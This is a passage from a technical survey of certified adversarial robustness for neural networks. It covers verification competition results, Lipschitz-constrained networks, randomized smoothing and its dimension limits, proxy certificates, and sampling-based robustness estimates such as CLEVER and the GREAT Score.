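| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, competition network | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| Intervals only, retuned | 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% |

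The newer methods improve certified accuracy over plain interval training by about ten percentage points at 2/255 and by half a point at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbation limits has stalled. SortNet, a 2022 network designed so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits this setting from its comparison because Lipschitz-based methods like SortNet have long performed best there.

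All these figures are probably somewhat too high as estimates for new images. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly choose their training settings using the test set. They did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set. The resulting trade-offs were worse in all cases at 2/255 and in almost all at 8/255.

The figures also depend on the verifier's time limit. For the competition network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58% of the test images after 1,000 seconds each, so the network's robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of the images timed out, so its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, it is unknown which network is more robust. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of the images timed out for either width.

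Narrowing such ranges with longer time limits takes a lot of computing time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours and the set of best trade-offs did not change.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP runs all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Special rules apply to counterexamples that depend on rounding errors. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related problems) gets 100.

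In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The table shows the top six tools and their places in 2025, which are taken from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
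| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | new |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 5 or 6 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 4 |

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 solved problems, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. These totals aren't comparable with those of 2026 because the benchmarks changed.

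The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which might have favoured its tool. α,β-CROWN would have won without them, since it had or shared the top score on all the other 17. A team at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. The organisers recorded one wrong answer for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck.

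SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much branching contributes. It runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 properties, while the winner proved 139.

The benchmarks differ widely in the kind and size of network:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
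|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety filters for chatbot text | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small YOLO object detector | not clearly stated | 66 of 72 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
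| Certified CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks | not stated | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Binarized traffic sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems let the adversary change only one pixel, which probably leaves most ReLUs fixed on or off. The vision transformers are tiny but much harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply and divide numbers that all depend on the input, so these layers stay nonlinear even when every ReLU is fixed on or off.

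The solved shares are not certified accuracies, because the proposers of several benchmarks removed the images that simple linear bounds could already certify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which a strong attack succeeded. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but since this second filter had removed nearly all known counterexamples, a program that always answered "robust" would have scored about as well. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

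α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 problems unsolved, and 190 of these asked whether an image classifier was locally robust. The traffic sign networks account for another nine. For those networks, the tools found counterexamples to up to 36 of the 45 properties, but no tool proved a single one.

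## Certificates from randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

Much of a verifier's work goes into finding how far a network's scores can move within the perturbation set. A limit on that movement, known beforehand, gives a certificate almost for free. The reasoning behind the abstention rule of Leino and colleagues, turned into a distance, gives

**certified radius = margin ÷ Lipschitz constant of the margin**

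One forward pass gives the margin, so the certificate costs no more than the prediction once the constant is known.

For the small network, m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ change, so the exact constant is 2. At (1, 0.5), m = 1, so the certified radius is 0.5, which is also the true robust radius. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard and rarely feasible for larger networks, so the usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. In this network, each of the two sums can change by 2 per unit of input change, the ReLUs cannot amplify a change, and the final difference can change by 2 per unit of change in the ReLU outputs. The product is therefore 4, which reduces the certified radius to 0.25.

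The product is too high because it assumes that both sums change by the maximum at once. When x₁ and x₂ both rise by t, x₁ + x₂ rises by 2t, but x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Such errors multiply with depth. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a linear network with 110 layers. Its Lipschitz constant is about 235, but the product is about 10¹⁰, so a certificate based on the product would be about 40 million times too small.

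### Networks built to have small constants

In the ℓ2 norm, the product of the layer constants equals the small network's true constant, 2. The first layer stretches every change by √2, and the last step stretches changes by at most √2. Designers of Lipschitz networks use the same effect with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Each such layer has a constant of 1, so the product for any number of them is also 1.

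*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, describes several ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training. Adding a penalty to the training loss is simple but makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Most methods instead compute the weights from unconstrained parameters θ with a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. Other methods start with an orthogonal matrix and apply a small rotation at each training step.

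A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a large certified radius, because the margins may be small too. For a classifier with several classes whose score vector has Lipschitz constant L, the certified ℓ2 radius is the margin between the top score and the runner-up, divided by √2·L. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. To certify a radius of ε, training therefore penalises every image whose margin is below √2·L·ε.

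Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They update orthogonal matrices directly and replace convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, shifts (with or without a change of sign) are the only convolutions that preserve all distances. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of two earlier designs at three ℓ2 radii.

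| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

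At the largest radius, synthetic training images added 12 points to BRONet, while the change from BRONet to LipNeXt added about one.

On ImageNet, the gain from scale also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.14, the largest LipNeXt reaches 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet reaches 40.7% with less than a twentieth of the parameters, but it needs synthetic images to do so and reaches only 37.6% without them. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, while the earlier network in the comparison reaches 14.2%.

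These certificates are deterministic, but most assume exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) warns that rounding in real hardware can make them false. The approach also excludes standard transformers, because an attention layer multiplies its input by weights computed from that same input. Its output can therefore change faster as the input grows, and no single constant bounds the rate of change everywhere. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

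### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. If f returns class A for a share of at least p of these noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g returns A everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of less than

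**R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)**

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

To see why this holds, fix a perturbation δ and suppose that p is all we know about f. The worst possible f returns A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, but for as few noisy copies of x + δ as possible. It therefore returns another class where noisy copies of x + δ land much more often than noisy copies of x. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these two frequencies depends only on the position along δ, so the worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns A on the side nearer x.

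The problem is now one-dimensional. For A to get a share p of the votes at x, the boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away, which is 1.16 in the example. Moving the input by 0.5 towards the boundary reduces A's share from 99% to 91%. The share falls to one half only when the input reaches the boundary, and any other f with the same p gives A at least as large a share after the same move. This radius is the largest that can be certified from p alone, because the worst-case f changes the label beyond it.

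Smoothing therefore gives another kind of Lipschitz bound. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. The noise enforces this bound, as orthogonal matrices do in a Lipschitz network.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input with f and take the most common class as a guess.
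2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often f returns that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is

**α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993**

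because with any smaller p, a unanimous result would occur less than once in 1,000 runs. Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.8, so no certificate can exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer. A million unanimous samples would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. An adversarial example for f can lie well inside the certified radius, so a system is protected only if it takes the vote for every prediction instead of running f once on the raw image. In the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, a vote over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and ended in abstention for 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate fell to 1%. An adversary can cause more abstentions, even within the certified radius, by bringing the vote close to a tie.

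Each certificate also has an error probability of up to 0.1%, so on average up to ten in 10,000 may be wrong. This error comes only from the sampling.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, and researchers have applied smoothing to control policies as well as classifiers. But useful radii require an f that works well on very noisy inputs. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28, far more than the radius of 1.16 in the example. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply if f was not trained on noisy images.

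A popular alternative is to remove the noise before classification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows Carlini and colleagues in passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise, and then through BEiT, an existing image classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. The theorem still applies because f is the denoiser and classifier together.

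### The dimension problem

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, whereas many threat models limit the ℓ∞ norm. An adversary who changes all d coordinates by ε makes an ℓ2 change of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, points out. On CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only about 2.3/255. Guaranteeing the common limit of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. For an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 converts to 0.33/255. This is less than one brightness step, so the converted guarantee covers no change to an ordinary digital image.

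Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that noise which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to ε√d on 99% of the pixels. As d grows, such noise eventually obscures the image. For example, certifying a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise and 100,000 samples would need σ of at least 1.6, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

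Blum and colleagues' result concerns guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so it doesn't limit methods that inspect a particular network, such as bound propagation. Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ can still work well at small limits. A limit of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes converted Gaussian certificates as achieving state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results. The same conversion applies to Lipschitz networks. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42 guarantees at least the same accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 1.9/255. The best network in the earlier table of verified models reaches 66.04% at 2/255.

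*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that certified ℓ2 radii also shrink as the input dimension d grows, citing an upper bound of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, however, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. Cohen and colleagues even argue that higher resolution helps, because a larger image of the same scene stays recognisable under stronger noise.

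### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii. The two rows marked 2026 come from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), which uses σ = 0.5 throughout. For the 2019 row, Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for each radius. A dash means the papers give no figure.

| Classifier | Passes per image | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
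|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.2% | – | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019 | 100,100 | – | 49% | 37% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2026 | 2,000 | 56.1% | 47.6% | – |
| Smoothed denoiser and BEiT, 2026 | 10,000 | – | 51.6% | – |

Smoothing's certified accuracy is about 15 points higher than LipNeXt's at both radii that can be compared in the table. It uses a much smaller network but needs thousands of times as many passes. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with smoothing took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Delattre and Cao estimate that Lipschitz methods can certify up to a radius of about 0.5, and smoothing up to about 3. LipNeXt has since certified predictions beyond 0.5, though with modest accuracy.

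At a radius of 0.14, the smoothed ResNet-50 with 2,000 passes received certificates for 70.1% of the images, but the certified label was wrong for about 14% of all images.

Lin and colleagues reduce the number of passes by replacing most of the network with a linear approximation around the input and using it to calculate the effect of the noise. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and say that the formal guarantee still holds. But their confidence bound accounts for the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not for the error of the approximation. Without a separate bound on the approximation error, the certificate is weaker evidence than one from ordinary smoothing.

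### Certificates for image segmentation

Speed matters even more for segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built such a network with a known Lipschitz constant in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. Each correctly labelled pixel gets a radius from its margin, and mislabelled pixels get a radius of zero. Because the adversary has one budget for the whole image, a set of pixels can change together only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². Adding the squares from the smallest upwards, and stopping before the total exceeds ε², gives the largest number of pixels that could be wrong.

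If four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, and ε = 0.1, the certificate cannot rule out a change to any one of them alone, because each radius is less than ε. The squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.0061, which is within the budget of ε² = 0.01. Adding the square of the third raises the sum to 0.0125, which exceeds the budget, so at most two of the four pixels can change at once.

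On street photographs from the Cityscapes data set, the Lipschitz network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 0.1 and took about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify, a smoothing method, reached 83.1% but needed 80 passes and about 62 seconds per image, making it roughly 600 times slower. The accuracy gap widened at ε = 0.17, where the Lipschitz network reached 77.3% and SegCertify 84.8%. Massena and colleagues tested SegCertify on only 100 images because it is slow.

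Both limits are very small for images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. At ε = 0.1, an adversary can change one colour value by about 25 steps, or all of them by about a seventieth of a step. The guarantee was also weak for finding polyps in endoscopy images. At ε = 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

### Proxy certificates

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed replacing most smoothing certificates with a cheap test, called a proxy, whose error rate they control statistically:

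1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the source that the system will face, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add one sample of noise to each image and record the network's score for the predicted class.
3. Choose a threshold that images without a full certificate rarely exceed.
4. In use, add one sample of noise to the new input, run the network once, and approve the prediction if the score exceeds the threshold.

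The goal is to limit an adversary to getting a changed label approved on at most 5% of inputs. The threshold must be set for a lower approval rate than 5%, because the calibration images are unaltered and an adversary can also raise the score. The argument behind smoothing gives a bound on the resulting increase in approvals. With σ = 0.5, an approval rate of 2.7% on unaltered images can rise to at most 5% within a radius of 0.14. To stay within 5% at a radius of 0.5, the rate on unaltered images must be below about 0.4%. At 0.75 it must be below 0.08%, which is too low to establish with a few hundred images. This is probably why the results for the basic method stop at 0.5.

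The proxy needs one forward pass per certificate, compared with 1,950 for smoothing. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. For the ResNet-50, certified accuracy falls from 56.1% to 48.5% at a radius of 0.14, and from 47.6% to 28.0% at 0.5. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input recovers the lost certificates at 0.14, but takes 829 passes on average.

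The system loses the guarantee for each input. The 5% limit is an average over future inputs and possible calibration sets, and the error rate can be higher for a particular class. To get a lower bound on robust accuracy, one must therefore subtract the permitted errors from the proxy's certified accuracy, which reduces it from 48.5% to 43.5%.

The average also holds only if the adversary alters inputs but doesn't choose which ones arrive. Someone who can submit many images from a class where the proxy often errs could push the error rate above 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large data sets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

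## Estimating robustness by sampling

Randomized smoothing uses random samples to certify a vote against worst-case perturbations. Testers can also perturb an input at random many times and count how often the output changes. This works for any model they can run, however large, but it only estimates how likely a random allowed perturbation is to change the output, which is a weaker result than an attack or a proof gives.

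The question needs a probability distribution over the perturbation set, such as the uniform distribution, in which every allowed perturbation is equally likely. The failure rate at an input x is then

**p(x) = P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) )**

where δ is a random draw from that distribution. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed this probability as a measure of robustness. A model is probabilistically robust at x, with tolerance ρ, if p(x) is at most ρ. Some papers count a failure whenever the output differs from the true label instead.

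Every locally robust model has a failure rate of zero, but so do some models that are not locally robust. The small network from the earlier sections, m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gives class A at (1, 0.5). With ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, the only allowed inputs in class B lie on the edge of the box where x₂ = 0. A random draw hits that edge with probability zero, so the failure rate is zero even though (1, 0) is an adversarial example.

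### How many samples a bound needs

If the failure rate is above ρ, then n independent draws all keep the original output with a probability below (1 − ρ)ⁿ. To conclude that the rate is at most ρ, with an error probability of at most α, a tester therefore needs n draws without a failure, where

**n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − ρ)) ≈ ln(1/α) / ρ**

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% takes 299 random draws with no failures. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number to 688, while lowering the bound to one in a million at 95% confidence increases it to about three million. The number of draws does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels.

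If k of the n draws fail, the exact binomial test that Mu and Lim use still gives a bound. The tester accepts that the failure rate is at most ρ if a rate of exactly ρ would produce k or fewer failures with probability at most α. Allowing one failure raises the required number of draws from 299 to 473. The tester has to fix n in advance, because sampling until the result looks good invalidates the stated confidence.

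### Random draws compared with a search

At ε = 0.51, the allowed box around (1, 0.5) runs from −0.01 to 1.01 in x₂. Class B occupies the strip where x₂ ≤ 0, which is about 1% of the box (0.01/1.02). All 100 uniform draws miss this strip with probability 0.9902¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. FGSM reaches it in one step, as shown earlier.

The difference is far larger in high dimensions. The linear score from the start has 3,072 weights of ±0.01. If the label changes when the score falls by 0.1, an adversary can change the label by shifting every input number by about 0.8/255. Uniform random changes of up to 8/255, ten times that limit, shift the score by only about 0.01 on average. They have a probability of about 10⁻²³ of shifting it by 0.1 in the harmful direction, so random sampling will almost certainly never find such a change.

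### Estimating rare failures

Webb and colleagues estimate very small failure rates with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method from statistics that breaks a rare event into a series of common ones:

1. Draw N random perturbations and compute the margin at each.
2. Keep the tenth of them with the lowest margins, and use the highest margin among these as the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or goes back above the level.
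4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where the output changes. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares kept.

At ε = 0.5001, about one perturbation in 10,000 changes the class the small network predicts. The four successive levels confine x₂ to roughly the lowest tenth, hundredth, thousandth and ten-thousandth of its range. Each level therefore covers about 0.1 of the one before it, and multiplying the four shares gives 0.0001.

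Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network, of which 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation of every one of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Direct sampling took about three minutes, and even with ten billion draws it missed the eight rarest. The method also runs on much larger models, such as an image classifier with about two million parameters, where an estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

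A violation found this way is an adversarial example and needs no statistical support. A result of zero does not prove that no violation exists, because the program stops and returns zero when its running estimate falls below a preset threshold. The estimate is unbiased only if the random steps sample each level perfectly, and it has no confidence level, unlike the count of failures in direct sampling. The share of inputs with a result of zero is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness, like accuracy under attack.

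### Training for most perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for training models to tolerate most perturbations instead of all of them. For each training image, the method draws random perturbations, finds the share ρ with the highest loss and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over that share. In finance this average is called the conditional value at risk. Lowering ρ moves the method from something close to ordinary training on noisy images towards training on the worst case.

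The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The third column is the share of images that keep the right label under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under random perturbations | Robust to 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
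| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistically trained model has the best figure in the third column and the worst in the last. At least 87% of the test images passed the 99% test and still had an adversarial example in the same box. The third column is also only an estimate. According to Mu and Lim, it is based on 100 draws per image, and an image with a true failure rate of 2% would pass the test about 40% of the time.

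Robey and colleagues also prove that in a simple problem with two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 limit, the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, for any fixed tolerance above zero. The loss doesn't vanish when the tolerance is zero. It vanishes for positive tolerances because a random perturbation in high dimensions hardly moves a linear score. They present the result as an escape from the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it also means that in high dimensions, probabilistic robustness requires almost nothing beyond ordinary accuracy in this problem.

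Adversarial training also helps against random perturbations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training in most cases improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness, though those methods kept higher clean accuracy. The table above fits this pattern. The probabilistically trained model leads in the third column because its clean accuracy is higher, but it loses 5 points between the first and third columns, while the adversarially trained model loses 2.

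### A probabilistic guarantee for new inputs

Mu and Lim argue that even deterministic certificates support only a probabilistic claim about the next input, since nobody knows in advance whether that input will have adversarial examples. They therefore propose directly measuring "tower robustness", the probability that the model is right on a random input after a random perturbation. The name comes from the tower law of probability, which implies that this probability equals the average of the success rates on individual inputs.

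To bound it, they run the binomial test on every test image. If a share P of the images passes with tolerance ρ and error probability α, tower robustness is at least

**(1 − ρ)(P − α) / (1 + α)**

With their default of 0.1 for both settings, even a perfect model gets a bound of only 74%. Stricter settings can raise the bound, so a developer gains nothing by choosing lax ones. A lax tolerance does, however, inflate the raw share of images that pass. An image with a deterministic certificate can skip the test and count as fully robust.

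The guarantee assumes that the test images are a random sample from the source of future inputs, and that the perturbations are drawn at random from the tested distribution and don't change the true label. The formula also doesn't account for the sampling error in P, which is estimated from the test images. A simpler method, which needs no tolerance, is to measure accuracy on test images that each have one random perturbation. With 10,000 images, this accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of tower robustness at 95% confidence.

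The second assumption excludes an adversary. Tower robustness is never lower than robust accuracy, but it can be much higher. On CIFAR-10, Mu and Lim's highest lower bound on tower robustness is over 90.6%, for a model trained with Robey and colleagues' method, while the bound for a PGD-trained model is slightly above 80%. In the table above, PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of a model trained with Robey and colleagues' method to 0.71% and that of a PGD-trained model to 47.07%.

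### CLEVER and the GREAT Score

Other methods use samples to estimate the robust radius, a worst-case quantity. CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts from the Lipschitz certificate, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant near the input. It samples gradients at random points around the input, records the largest ones and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient anywhere in the region. This gives an estimate of a lower bound on the radius, but not a certificate, because the true maximum gradient may be larger than the estimated one.

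In the same year, Ian Goodfellow objected that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the radius. Suppose the small network first rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth, with a steep ramp one millionth wide in place of each jump. A thousand random samples then have about a 98% chance of missing every ramp. If they do, all the sampled gradients are zero and the estimated radius is infinite, although lowering x₂ from 0.5 to just below 0.05 still changes the class. Webb and colleagues note that, in practice, CLEVER's supposed lower bound is often higher than a known upper bound on the same radius. CLEVER scores averaged over a test set have the same weakness.

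Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, aim to estimate the average ℓ2 radius over a data distribution. They draw images from a generative model and run the classifier once on each. An image's score is √(π/2), about 1.25, times the margin between the probabilities of the right class and the runner-up, or zero if the classifier is wrong. The GREAT Score is the average of these scores, and by their theorem, it is a certified lower bound on the average radius.

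The theorem can't be right as stated. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 doesn't change any label or radius, but it pushes the network's probabilities towards 0 and 1. In the small network, the input (1, 0.01) has a radius of only 0.01, but it gets nearly the maximum score of 1.25 if the probability of class A is the logistic function of 1,000 × m. If a generator produces only such inputs, the average is wrong too. The proof fails because it bounds how fast an average changes as the generator's random input changes, then applies that bound to changes in the image.

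Li and colleagues' results show the same dependence on scale. Adjusting the temperature, a constant that rescales a model's raw outputs, raised one CIFAR-10 model's GREAT Score from 0.507 to 1.216. They also tested 20 images on that model and found that each image's score was below the distance at which an attack succeeded, but this doesn't establish a bound for other images or models.

The score is better understood as a measure of average confidence, which often correlates with robustness. Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, its rank correlation with the RobustBench leaderboard was 0.66, rising to 0.90 after Li and colleagues tuned the temperature using attack results. Computing it is 800 to 2,000 times faster than running AutoAttack and requires only output probabilities, so the researchers could apply it to six online face recognition services that classify gender, all of which scored lower on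 faces with glasses.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits the GREAT Score by class. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. In one of the leaderboard's strongest models, cats scored 0.283 and cars 0.616. Shah and colleagues also replaced the attack results in the tuning step with clean accuracies, which gave a rank correlation of 0.87. This assumes that more robust models are also more accurate on clean images, which they concede may not hold across different architectures. They call their class scores certified, but the error in the theorem affects these scores too. The scores can still help a tester choose which classes to test with a proper attack.

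### The distribution of verified radii

Bosman and colleagues sample inputs, not perturbations. For each input, they search for the largest ε that a complete verifier can prove safe, testing several values at once. When the verifier proves a value safe, they drop the smaller ones, and when it finds an adversarial example, they drop the larger ones.

Each radius is guaranteed for its own input, but the distribution of radii is only an estimate for new inputs. For the 12 digit-recognition networks discussed earlier, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in radii between training and test images. The radii of 11 of these networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For most of the adversarially trained networks, the radii did not fit this distribution.

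Knowing the shape of the distribution of robustness radii would let a tester predict how many unseen inputs have a very small radius, but the evidence is weakest for such radii. Each network was tested on at most 100 images. If none of them has a radius below a given value, a tester can conclude at best, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of inputs do.

### Sensor noise and adversaries

A failure rate is the right measure when chance produces the perturbations. If sensor noise makes a detector miss a pedestrian in one of every million frames, then at 30 frames per second it will miss one about every nine hours, if the misses are independent. An engineer can compare this with the rate that the rest of the system tolerates. A worst-case test would show only that some noise pattern causes a miss. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that when failures are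 possible, the probability also indicates how likely they are.

The tested distribution must resemble the real noise. Independent changes to every pixel mostly cancel out, as in the linear example. But vibration or a flickering lamp changes many pixels together, and the failure rate may then be much higher. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for cases where the distribution is unknown.

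A low failure rate offers little protection against an adversary. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more in this setting than how common failures are, and that their method can miss failures in very small regions. Even an attacker who submits perturbations at random, without searching for failures, has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts if the failure rate is one in 10,000.

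## Where certificates and attack results disagree

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound the same robust accuracy from opposite sides. If both figures refer to the same model, images, norm and ε, the gap between them has two parts:

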